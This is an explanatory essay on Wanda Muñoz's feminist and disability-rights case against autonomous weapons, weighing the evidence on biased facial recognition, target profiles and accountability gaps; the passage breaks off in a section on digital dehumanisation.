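# Wanda Muñoz's feminist and intersectional case against autonomous weapons

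## Who Wanda Muñoz is and what she argues

Wanda Muñoz is a Mexican consultant on disability rights, assistance to victims of war, and disarmament. She campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many campaigners want such a treaty because they think a machine should never decide who dies, or because they doubt that a machine could obey the laws of war. Muñoz shares both worries. She also argues that autonomous weapons would disproportionately harm women, LGBTI+ people, darker-skinned and Indigenous people, and people with disabilities, and that they would strengthen the inequalities that already expose these groups to violence.

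Muñoz came to the subject of autonomous weapons through her work on landmines and cluster munitions. In a 2020 interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, an organisation founded by women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, she said she began her career about fifteen years earlier, working with people with disabilities, especially victims of anti-personnel mines, including women and children who had never fought. She worked on implementing the Mine Ban Treaty, then joined the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives over a wide area and leave some of them unexploded for years. She wanted the treaty on cluster munitions to include victim assistance, so that states would have to provide care and support for survivors as well as end the weapon, and she contributed to the provisions on this in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. She also helped develop a Latin American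 network of survivors of mines and other explosive remnants of war, which started in 2019.

Talking with landmine survivors, above all women with disabilities, changed how Muñoz thought about harm. Mines had taken limbs and livelihoods from both men and women, but some of the women had then been abandoned by their husbands and left to raise their children alone. Afrodescendant and Indigenous women faced even more discrimination. The harm a mine caused depended partly on who the victim was, so Muñoz now asks of any military technology "who will benefit from it and who will be harmed".

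Muñoz moved from work on mines to autonomous weapons through SEHLAC, the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean. SEHLAC belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty since 2012. According to her entry in the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, she began working on AI in 2017, starting with autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict and turning to civilian AI later. In 2020 Mexico's foreign ministry nominated her as an independent expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI, where she led the design of a research project on gender equality and diversity. She also belongs to the Latin American chapter of the Feminist AI Research Network, which the group Women at the Table leads with two technological universities, one in Mexico and one in Costa Rica, according to the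 digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2023).

Muñoz has noticed a tension between the two halves of her career. Frameworks for ethical AI tend to explicitly exclude military uses. At a 2025 panel in Mexico City, recorded by the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she described asking people from UNESCO and other bodies why. They answered that the military was outside their mandate. She said she could read that for herself, but wanted to know the logic behind the omission and who gains and who suffers from it.

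### Her texts and appearances

Muñoz wrote her longest works on the subject with co-authors, so the claims in them are as much theirs as hers. Her words appear without co-authors only in the interviews, the panels and one short paper.

- In February 2020 she presented a paper on AI, ethics and humanitarian law at a forum of the Mexican Senate. She wrote it alone, and it supplied the opening chapter of the report that followed.
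- Later in 2020 came the SEHLAC report by Muñoz and Díaz, *Los riegos de las armas autónomas*, with an English version in 2021. Mariana Díaz is a lawyer who specialises in gender and disability. The two go group by group through the people they expect these weapons to harm most.
- The Nobel Women's Initiative interview, also of 2020, is the most compact statement of her views in her own words.
- That year she was also a guest, alongside the technologist Liz O'Sullivan, on *We Won't be Killed by Robots (phew!)*, an episode of When Feminists Rule the World, a feminist podcast.
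- In March 2021 she and Díaz published a chapter in a Colombian university volume on disability, armed conflict and peacebuilding. Its title calls autonomous weapons an unacceptable reproduction of systems of oppression in military technology.
- In November 2022 Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022), in *The risks of autonomous weapons*, set out the disability argument at full length in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which carried the article in a 2023 issue on disability in armed conflict. Muñoz is the fourth author. The others are Díaz, who has a disability herself, Anderson Henao Orozco, a blind social worker, and Jesús Martínez, who survived an anti-personnel mine in El Salvador.
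- At the 2025 Mexico City panel she spoke with Marwa Fatafta, Matt Mahmoudi and Karen Palacio about the use of AI in Gaza.

### The terms

The 2022 article uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised set of sensor readings or data that represents the kind of thing to attack. The person who activated it hasn't chosen the particular target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. A pressure-activated landmine comes close to this in a very crude form. Its profile is weight on a plate, and a child can weigh enough to set it off. Muñoz's new work is therefore more closely related to her old work than it may seem.

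Diplomats have argued over the wording since 2014, when talks began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty forum in Geneva. They did not reach a preliminary agreement on a definition until September 2026, which 168 countries welcomed, as Morales (2026) reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system recommends targets to a person, who formally decides whether to attack. At the Mexico City panel, Muñoz gave the example of Lavender, a system that Israel's army has used in Gaza to generate targets. By her account, soldiers took an average of about twenty seconds between receiving a recommendation and launching the attack, which left little time to check the recommendation. She thinks armies keep the soldier in the process largely as cover, so they can say a human made the decision.

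That complaint depends on a standard for what counts as a real decision. The campaign calls its standard meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand and decide on each use of force, not merely approve it. Kanetake uses feminist theory to analyze the debate in the 2025 chapter *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and counts the phrase among the central concepts of the international negotiations.

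In 2020 Muñoz and Díaz defined autonomous weapons as those that could select and attack targets without *meaningful* human control. Read literally, that definition might include Lavender, since a twenty-second approval is hardly meaningful. The Red Cross definition excludes Lavender because a person does intervene, and by 2025 Muñoz was distinguishing autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. The distinction matters because journalists and researchers have mostly documented decision support in Gaza, and extending that evidence to weapons with no human in the loop requires a further argument.

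The last term is intersectionality, which the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. It is the analysis of how forms of discrimination, such as racism and sexism, combine to put a person at a distinct disadvantage. Suppose a company hires white women for its offices and Black men for its factory floor. It can show that it employs both women and Black people, yet it may never have hired a Black woman. Someone who checks for sexism and racism separately will miss the discrimination against Black women. Crenshaw argued that feminist and antiracist politics had both overlooked them. The same analysis applies to Muñoz's mine survivors. When a woman is poor, disabled and Indigenous, the three problems compound because each one closes off ways of coping with the others.

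### The general objections and the one about who suffers

Much of Muñoz's case would hold even if autonomous weapons treated everyone alike. The opening chapter of the 2020 report, the part that comes from her Senate paper, groups the objections under ethics, human rights, humanitarian law, security and technology.

The ethical objection is that a weapon which takes life-or-death action without meaningful human participation offends human dignity. This objection would apply equally to an autonomous weapon that worked flawlessly.

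The legal objection does depend on how well the machine works. Humanitarian law requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, spare people who are out of the fight, and do no more damage than victory needs. The report says autonomous weapons would very probably violate these principles. In her interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, Muñoz went further and called it "impossible to program a machine to respect principles". The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Her reason for the stronger one, which she gave in 2025, is that telling a civilian from a fighter depends on context, which changes constantly in war. That is a reason to expect many errors, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever make fewer than frightened soldiers do. An objection that would still hold if the machines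 improved has to rest on the ethical argument.

On security, Muñoz expects leaders to start wars more readily when their own troops are out of danger, which would harm civilians in the country under attack. She also expects police forces to acquire the weapons and armed groups to copy them. Her technical worries include lost communications and hacking. A hacked autonomous weapon would be hard to spot because these weapons are supposed to react to changes around them, and sabotage might look like such a reaction. She also raises the "black box" problem. A system that relies on machine learning can't provide reasons for attacking one thing and not another, so victims would struggle to hold anyone responsible.

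Her distinctive objection first appears under human rights, where it is easy to overlook. She stated it most clearly as a separate objection in a statement for *Forces of Change IV* (2020), published by UNLIREC, the UN's disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean. "In addition to ethical and legal objections", she said, states should ban these weapons because of their disproportionate impact on historically marginalised people and on the Global South, which already suffers the worst consequences of every other kind of weapon.

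Díaz Figueroa and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument, using people with disabilities as the main case. Civilian AI makes more mistakes about some groups than about others (error rates in facial analysis are the usual example), and they expect military systems to have the same fault. They add that military and police operations have already killed and injured people with disabilities in ways that other people did not face. In an attack, they argue, someone who can't run or can't hear a warning is in more danger, and afterwards has more trouble reaching a hospital, humanitarian aid or a court. They also point out that states decide which weapons are lawful without consulting the organisations that represent people with disabilities.

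Only the first of these steps is about biased software. As with minefields, an autonomous weapon with no bias would still do more damage to a person who can't get out of the way, and that person would still have a harder time afterwards. Refuting the claim about biased recognition would therefore not refute the whole argument.

The first step has the least direct evidence, as the article concedes. Nobody has used autonomous weapons on a large scale, so nobody has documented their biases. The article argues that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to claim that the bias that researchers keep finding in civilian systems would not carry over to military ones. That may be right, but the argument relies on an analogy, and its strength depends on how much a given weapon's sensors and software have in common with the civilian systems that researchers have tested.

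### What she takes from others and what she adds

Others had brought feminism and antiracism to this debate before Muñoz, and she and her co-authors credit them. They take the link between weapons and masculinity from Ray Acheson, whose 2020 papers on the subject were published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). On this view, men learn to treat violence as a legitimate way to prove strength and courage and to offer protection, and the supposed need for ever more weapons both depends on that lesson and reinforces it. They also draw on Acheson's argument that autonomous weapons are more than pieces of equipment and have to be understood "within the wider context of power and violence". WILPF was still promoting feminist and antimilitarist perspectives on military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN.

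Muñoz and Díaz draw on Hayley Ramsay-Jones's work on race. She argued in 2020 that AI isn't neutral and that racism enters at each stage of a system's life, from design through production and distribution to regulation. Like her, they expect autonomous weapons to amplify, not just reproduce, the inequalities of power that rest on racial hierarchies.

Muñoz's work draws more loosely on Marissa Conway. Conway's *Smashing the Patriarchy* (2020), written for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, made the feminist case against killer robots, with chapters on militarised masculinity, gender-based violence, and racism and imperialism. The 2022 article lists her among those who had already looked at marginalised populations. The SEHLAC report uses the Centre's account of feminist foreign policy, an approach that judges security policy by its effects on women and marginalised groups rather than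 by military strength.

Muñoz and her co-authors' first contribution is a focus on Latin America. The region's own AI industry concentrates on fields such as finance, health and education, so the weapons would mostly come from elsewhere, and Muñoz and Díaz ask how they would arrive. Governments might buy them for police work and surveillance. Smugglers might also bring them in. The report cites Marcelo Ebrard, then Mexico's foreign minister, who said in 2019 that 2.2 percent of the arms sold in the United States pass into Mexico. Or the weapons might be used on the border between the two countries to stop migrants. Drones already patrol there, and Muñoz and Díaz recall that people have called for landmines along it. These scenarios are conjecture, since the weapons barely existed in 2020, but other weapons and surveillance tools have already taken the same routes. Muñoz and Díaz also think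 the region is well placed to lead on a ban. Latin America declared itself free of nuclear weapons under a 1967 treaty, and in 2010 Central America became the first region in the world free of anti-personnel mines.

The other addition is disability, on which they had little earlier work to borrow from. The 2020 report's chapter on it appeared the year before Gerard Quinn, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, raised autonomous weapons in his own reports. The chapter centres on ableism, a value system that treats certain standards of body, mind and behaviour as necessary for a life of worth. It argues that engineers who have grown up with those standards will unintentionally build them into a weapon's model of a normal person. It then lists people who don't fit: someone who moves at wheelchair height and speed, someone deaf who can't obey a shouted order,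 and someone with a psychosocial disability whose sudden movements a machine might classify as a threat. The 2022 article repeats the list with additions. The list contains no measurements, and no one had tested a weapon on any of these cases. It draws on what its authors know about living with a disability, two from their own and a third from the consequences of a mine, and it gives a developer or weapons reviewer specific situations to test.

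## Does biased recognition make biased weapons?

Muñoz and her co-authors never set out the argument about biased software as a list, but it runs like this:

1. Civilian AI makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others.
2. Autonomous weapons would use the same techniques, or similar ones.
3. War is less controlled than civilian life, so the mistakes would be at least as bad there.
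4. So the people these weapons killed by mistake would come disproportionately from the groups that civilian AI already gets wrong.

Nearly all the published evidence concerns civilian AI. Much of it is good, but some of it does not measure what Muñoz and her co-authors take it to measure.

### What the studies measured

Muñoz and Díaz begin with MIT Media Lab research, which they cite from a New York Times article. They write that facial recognition has an error rate of 1% for lighter-skinned men, 19% for darker-skinned men and 35% for darker-skinned women.

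The research is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap, so *Gender Shades* also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and skin colour varied most. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's product mislabelled almost a quarter of the darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned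 women.

The 19% error rate for darker-skinned men isn't in the paper, which reports 6.0% for Microsoft's product, 12.0% for IBM's and 0.7% for Face++. The nearest figure is 19.2 percentage points, the largest gap in error rates between darker and lighter faces with men and women combined. Perhaps someone mistook that gap for an error rate, but this is a guess. The 2022 article by Díaz Figueroa and colleagues correctly gives the two maximum rates, 0.8% and 34.7%, and no others.

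Both texts also describe these as errors of *recognition*, a more important mistake than the wrong number. The products only assigned a sex to the person in a portrait. They did not identify the person or determine whether the person was a combatant. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that other researchers would have to find out whether the gaps persisted in other tasks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether face recognition makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people kept citing studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies hadn't tested. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a string of numbers, scores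 how similar two strings are, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

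Muñoz and Díaz, citing a Washington Post report of the study, describe this as up to a hundred times more errors for dark-skinned men and Asian people than for white men. That factor is correct only for false positives with some of the algorithms. Some of the study's other results would have supported their case. With US police mugshots, Native Americans had the highest false positive rates of any group, and with most algorithms women had rates two to five times those of men. Children and old people also had raised rates. However, several developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, and a number of algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces.

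Neither study covers every group in Muñoz's argument. NIST's data recorded sex, age, and race or country of birth, but not disability. The products tested in *Gender Shades* labeled faces only as male or female, and Buolamwini and Gebru noted that this ignores transgender people. Muñoz and Díaz concede that researchers have studied bias against LGBTI+ people less, but they call such bias highly probable.

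Since then the gaps have closed in some products and stayed open in others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with tables from March 2025, still ranks algorithms by how far their error rates differ between groups. NIST explains that false positive rates differ even when the photographs are excellent, which can happen when a developer has trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group. False negatives depend far more on the photograph. They increase when dark skin is poorly lit or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or very short person. The camera height example is the closest NIST comes to discussing the wheelchair user on Muñoz and Díaz's list.

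The gaps can still be very large in systems that the police use every day. Britain's Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. According to Tom Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The laboratory also tested an algorithm from the company Idemia, meant for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of settings, this algorithm found every true match and made no false ones for any group.

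Civilian AI doesn't have to make more errors on some groups than on others, though much of what is in use still does. Fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. In a news release, NIST (2019) noted that the most equitable search algorithms in its study were also among the most accurate.

### False alarms and missed people

Muñoz and her co-authors mostly write about "error" without distinguishing false alarms from misses, which can have opposite effects in a weapon. Suppose 10,000 people live in a town and 100 of them are combatants (all numbers in this example are invented). An autonomous weapon scans everyone once and attacks anyone whose readings match its target profile for a combatant. Half of the 9,900 civilians belong to group A and half to group B. The false-alarm rate is 1% for group A and 5% for group B.

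The weapon will attack about 50 civilians from group A and about 250 from group B. If it also attacks 90 of the 100 combatants, more than three-quarters of the people it attacks will be civilians, and five in six of those civilians will be from group B.

If the developer removes the bias by bringing group B's rate down to 1%, the weapon still attacks 99 civilians, more than the 90 combatants it attacks. Civilians outnumber combatants so heavily in this town that even a 1% error rate produces more wrong targets than right ones. Removing the bias saves about 200 people, but no army could lawfully use the weapon there.

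Failing to recognise the ten combatants was also an error, but it saved their lives. If the software were worse at recognising group B's fighters, they would benefit.

Recognition failures put people at risk when the software's job is to hold fire. If a weapon attacks vehicles unless it detects a civilian nearby, anyone it fails to recognise as a person loses that protection. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues list similar failures in civilian life. Face and iris recognition may not work for someone who has an eye deviation or can't hold their head straight, and people without fingers can't use fingerprint readers. They have heard from disabled people who couldn't open a bank account because the bank couldn't record their biometric data. A weapon that spared only the people it could identify would endanger the same people.

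The implications of an error rate for a weapon depend on what the weapon is designed to detect. NIST's false positives bear most directly on a weapon that targets named people by their faces, since a false match would mean killing the wrong person. *Gender Shades* would bear on a weapon whose target profile included being male, because the software could misclassify a woman as a man and so make her a target. Profiling by gender would be objectionable even if the software never made this mistake.

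An army may also use its weapon in a country where nearly everyone belongs to group B. A comparison between neighbours in the town then shows no inequality, but the weapon attacks 495 civilians instead of 99. The inequality is between this town and the places where the developer got its data. The results for Chinese algorithms suggest that where a developer works makes a difference. This version of the argument fits Muñoz's concern for the Global South fairly well.

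### From photographs to weapons

Many weapons don't analyse faces. Some home in on radar signals, and others respond to heat or to the shape of a vehicle. Skin colour makes no difference to a missile that follows a radar beam, so the evidence from facial analysis is irrelevant to weapons like that.

A heat sensor could still introduce other kinds of bias, because it registers height, posture and movement, which differ for a person in a wheelchair or on crutches. Training data can also be biased, whatever sensor the weapon uses. Just Security's *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* describes "signature strikes", in which armed forces attack people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. If an army counts the dead as combatants because they were men of fighting age, and developers then train software on those records, the software will reproduce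 the army's assumption.

Weapons software can go wrong in the same way as civilian AI, because it also learns from data that people have collected and labelled, and it reproduces their gaps and prejudices. The particular error rates don't carry over, so nobody can apply the 34.7% error rate from a set of parliamentary portraits to a drone.

War plausibly makes matters worse, and there is some evidence for this. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately used posed portraits, and expected higher error rates with less controlled images. In a NIST study, Grother and colleagues found that with standardised police mugshots, Black Americans had the lowest false negative rates of any group. With hastier photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. Poor conditions can apparently create an inequality that good conditions prevent.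 But these errors were failures to match, which would lead a weapon searching for named people to overlook a target rather than attack the wrong person. The study also used no surveillance video, which would have been closer to what a drone records.

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues borrow a distinction from the Argentine researcher Vanina Martínez between bias about groups of people, which comes from prejudiced data, and bias about context. Bias about context arises because developers can train a system on only a limited range of situations, and war keeps producing situations outside that range. This would make the weapon worse for everyone. It is harder to say whether it would also affect some groups more than others, and nobody has tested this.

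Muñoz and Díaz also offer two weaker pieces of evidence. The first is Tay, a chatbot that was repeating racist and misogynist language from users within a day of its release in 2016. An army has little reason to let strangers retrain its weapons, though hackers might try. The second is that Amazon and IBM suspended police use of their facial recognition in June 2020. Muñoz and Díaz argue that if the technology is unfit for policing, its use in weapons is inconceivable. This is a fair point about standards, but it holds only while the technology remains unfit.

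### Better data and better tests

One objection is that biased systems can improve. In slides with results up to 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST reports "broad durable gains" in accuracy and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. That risk seems greater for weapons than for passport gates, because armies keep weapons in service for decades.

Díaz Figueroa, Muñoz and their co-authors reply that more inclusive data won't solve the problem. They rely on Meredith Whittaker and others at the AI Now Institute, who argue that developers build data sets around rigid categories and that disability doesn't fit into any. This reply looks too pessimistic for skin colour, given how well Idemia's algorithm did, but it is much stronger for disability. A developer can photograph more dark-skinned people, but disabled people don't share an appearance or a way of moving, and one person may have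 several impairments that interact. The article's example is an Indigenous woman with a hearing impairment who uses her own people's sign language. A developer would need a great many such categories and would have few examples of each.

Muñoz and Díaz also reply that nobody can program a soldier's grasp of context into a robot. That was a better argument when programmers wrote the rules. A system that learns doesn't need a rule for every situation, so the argument now depends on how the system behaves in situations unlike its training data. War will produce many of these, but how often the system fails in them is an empirical question, and the answer may change.

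Governments could test for bias before they buy a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review whether they can use a new weapon lawfully. A reviewer could run the software on people of different skin colours, sexes and ages, and on the cases in Muñoz and Díaz's list, and refuse the weapon if it raised too many false alarms or spread them too unevenly across groups. According to a piece in Just Security, neither Article 36 nor the Red Cross's 2006 guide to such reviews mentions gender. The piece calls for states to examine training data as part of the review and to bring in gender specialists. It adds that few people record how war harms civilian men and women differently, so a reviewer may have little to compare the results with. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had ever formally specified how large a gap between groups is tolerable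 in any use of biometrics, so reviewers have no set pass mark.

An institution can also test a system, find bias and keep using it. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that her department had the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024. It published the results in December 2025. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told her office about the bias before, despite regular contact. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had meanwhile successfully lobbied against a measure that addressed the bias, because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. This happened in peacetime, in a country with a data regulator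 and a free press. A defence ministry that reviewed its own weapon in secret, during a war, would be under much less pressure to act on what it found.

### "Humans are biased too"

Soldiers and police officers already kill people out of prejudice or because they misread them, and Díaz Figueroa and colleagues document cases of this. An army might therefore argue that a biased machine only needs to be less biased than the soldier it replaces. If it were less biased, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths, many of them in the groups Muñoz wants to protect.

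The 2022 article answers that human prejudice is no excuse for building it into weapons. That's true, but it doesn't deal with the case in which the machine does better. Muñoz and Díaz have a stronger reply about scale. A prejudiced soldier endangers the people in front of him, whereas biased software acts the same way in every weapon that runs it, without the social pressures that restrain people. (A correction would spread just as widely, if someone made one.)

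Their main reply is that a biased human can be held to account. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the operator didn't choose the target, the commander may not have foreseen the attack, and the programmer wrote general-purpose software years earlier. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, whom both texts cite, calls this an accountability gap and argues that neither criminal nor civil law would reliably hold any of these people responsible. Muñoz and Díaz say more bluntly that the law is made for people, not for robots.

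Yet Díaz Figueroa and colleagues include a case that is awkward for this argument, because humans chose the target. In 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general called it an "honest mistake" and blamed errors of execution and communication. The Pentagon disciplined nobody and said it was looking into "condolence payments" for the families, who were still demanding justice when the article was written.

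They use the Kabul case to show that victims of remote warfare already seldom get justice, and that autonomy would make it harder to get. The case also weakens their contrast between people and machines. If the reply to "humans are biased too" is that humans face consequences, in Kabul they didn't. A more modest version of the reply survives, which is that an investigator could at least ask those involved what they had seen and why they fired, and the Pentagon could have punished them had it wanted to. With an autonomous weapon there may be no such decision to examine.

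Adding human review doesn't guarantee much either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests after false face matches in the United States up to March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

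States could narrow the gap by agreeing in advance that whoever launches an autonomous weapon answers for what it does. Muñoz's earlier work suggests another remedy. Under the victim assistance provisions she helped write into the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a survivor has a claim to care because of the injury, even if no one can identify the person to blame.

### Unequal or indiscriminate?

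Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so campaigners would hardly need a new treaty if bias made autonomous weapons indiscriminate. But the term covers only weapons that an army can't aim at a specific military target, or whose effects it can't limit as the law requires.

Being biased is different from being indiscriminate. A weapon with false-alarm rates of 0.01% for one group and 0.05% for another is biased, but may still tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier. The invented weapon with an equal rate of 1% is unbiased, yet in that town it attacks more civilians than combatants. Whether a weapon is indiscriminate depends on how high its error rate is, above all for the group that fares worst, and on how many civilians are around. Even if the same weapon had a rate of 5%, it would attack only one civilian on average in a barracks with 100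 combatants and 20 civilians. That death might still be unlawful, but a weapon is indiscriminate "by nature" only if it is indiscriminate wherever anyone uses it, and this one isn't. Bias can support the narrower claim that using a particular weapon on a particular population would be indiscriminate because its software can't tell civilians from fighters there.

Unequal error rates fit better under another rule. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires that protected people be treated the same, "without any adverse distinction" based on race, religion or political opinion. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite Gerard Quinn's view that the rule is broad enough to include disability. Under this rule, the inequality itself is the violation, whatever the overall error rate. But the rule concerns people in the hands of a warring party or an occupying power, so a lawyer would have to show that it also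 covers someone being scanned by a drone.

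## Profiling people and reducing them to data

The target profile that triggers an autonomous weapon may include heat, shape, weight, sound and movement. A developer can write the profile by hand or train software on examples that people have labelled as targets and non-targets. Either way, the weapon cannot directly detect whether someone is a combatant, which is what matters in law. It can only detect features its designers expect combatants to have.

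Human Rights Watch (2023) cited weight and heat as criteria that may seem neutral, but warned that machines would probably reflect their programmers' biases whatever the criteria. This is doubtful for the crudest profiles, because a weapon that attacks anything as warm as a human body treats everybody the same. For the same reason, no army could lawfully use it near civilians. To spare civilians, designers must add assumptions about how fighters look and behave, and those assumptions may be prejudiced.

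In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, Chandler (2021) describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks armed with spears to attack balloons. Red balloons stood for enemy fighters and other colours for civilians. Real fighters often have no such marker, so developers would have to look for one in data from past wars. In Afghanistan, Chandler notes, gender and age helped decide whom soldiers could treat as a target. Software trained on data from that war would probably turn the soldiers' judgement into a fixed rule. Deleting gender from the data might not help, because clothing and weapons can reveal it.

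Little is known about the profiles that actual weapons use. Chandler's example is the Kargu-2, a drone that may have hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. It is unclear whether a person was operating it. The maker's promotional video shows the drone exploding in front of a square.

### The "standard" person

Muñoz and Díaz expect the data behind autonomous weapons to be based on a "standard" person who moves, speaks, reacts and understands in typical ways. Software that looks for threatening behaviour needs a baseline of ordinary behaviour, and people far from that baseline will set it off more often. Not every target profile relies on such a standard, since a landmine responds only to weight.

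Someone in a wheelchair or on crutches moves at an unusual height and speed, and a crutch has an outline similar to a rifle's. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite Gerard Quinn's doubt that a weapon could judge whether an assistive device makes its user a threat. A person with a psychosocial disability may shout, move suddenly or fail to respond, and a weapon might classify any of these as hostile. Frightened people do the same things under fire, so this profile would endanger many civilians, especially people in severe distress. Some indirect evidence suggests that unusual positions confuse software. Chandler reports that image recognition accuracy fell from 97% on a standard collection to 50–55% on photographs of objects tipped over or seen from odd angles in cluttered rooms. Nobody has published such a test on people in wheelchairs.

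A weapon that broadcasts an order and treats disobedience as a threat endangers deaf people, however well its cameras detect them, because they can't hear the order. A blind person would miss a visual signal, a colour-blind person might misread it, and a person with an intellectual disability might not understand it. The Indigenous woman in the article's example, who signs in her own people's language, might be explaining that she is unarmed, but the weapon would register only moving hands. A soldier probably wouldn't understand her signs either, but he could see that she was trying to tell him something.

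Communication can fail in these ways only if a weapon gives warnings and waits for an answer, which seems more likely at a border or in policing than on a battlefield. A weapon that gave no warning would still disadvantage deaf people, because others often know to run when they hear an attack.

Muñoz and Díaz also worry about people who don't look or sound the way a designer expects a man or a woman to. They mention height, build, hair, clothes, tone of voice and whether someone reacts aggressively or passively. This would matter if the profile used gender, directly or through a proxy. A weapon that treated men as likely fighters might count a woman with short hair and a deep voice as a man. They also fear that weapons would fail to recognise children. At a 2021 panel, the political scientist Sarah Shoker gave an example of this from human targeting, where the category of "military-aged males"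 often includes boys as young as 15.

A profile like that is most dangerous to the men who fit it. Chandler warns that software may class civilian men as combatants because the people who supplied the data had already classed them that way. A later UNIDIR factsheet repeats the warning and adds that a weapon may mistake women for non-human objects. If gendered profiles became common, most of the civilians these weapons killed directly might be men. This doesn't fit easily with the claim that autonomous weapons would harm women most. It fits intersectional analysis well, though, because being male is usually an advantage but can be fatal for someone who is also young and from a district that an army regards as hostile.

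### What soldiers and police already do

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that armed forces and police already misread disabled people, and that autonomous weapons would make the same mistakes. Some of their cases are much better evidence about machines than others.

The closest precedent is a killing that Human Rights Watch documented in Cameroon, where soldiers shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. In Jerusalem, Israeli police shot dead an autistic Palestinian man, allegedly because he did not respond as they expected. These two deaths show that armed men sometimes treat silence as a threat, though not how often, and a developer could easily build the same inference into a weapon.

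The Colombian case is much bigger and fits the argument less well. Colombians use the term "false positives" for civilians whom soldiers killed and then presented as fighters who had died in combat. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that tries crimes from Colombia's armed conflict, has put the possible number at 6,402. It doesn't say how many of the victims had disabilities, but researchers at the Universidad de los Andes found that they included deaf people and people with epilepsy, bipolar disorder and intellectual disabilities. Soldiers tricked people with intellectual disabilities into coming with them and killed them knowing that they weren't fighters, which is evidence of cruelty rather than poor recognition. The case is still a warning about training data, because the army's records listed civilians as dead guerrillas.

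The third piece of evidence is an estimate that disabled people make up 30% to 50% of those killed by police in the United States. It comes from a 2016 Ruderman Family Foundation white paper by David Perry and Lawrence Carter-Long that studied media coverage from 2013 to 2015. Muñoz and Díaz acknowledge that the country has no reliable national database. News reports may not mention a disability, and the comparison with the general population depends heavily on how disability is defined. By a broad definition, about a quarter of American adults are disabled, so the low end of the estimate is only slightly above their share of the population and the high end is about double it. Police also answer many calls about people in a mental health crisis, so the figure partly reflects whom they meet and not only how they judge them.

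The article concludes from these cases that giving biased weapons to such institutions "could only result in additional and specific risks" for disabled people. "Could only" is too strong. A machine doesn't panic when someone fails to answer, and if its developers had tested it on deaf people, it might do better than the soldiers in Cameroon. But an institution that hasn't taught its staff to expect deaf people seems unlikely to insist on that test.

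### Digital dehumanization

In most of these cases, the worry is that a weapon would misclassify someone. Stop Killer Robots also uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for a wrong that doesn't depend on error. Its *Digital Dehumanisation* defines the term as a process in which "humans are reduced to data, which is then used to make decisions" or take actions that harm them.

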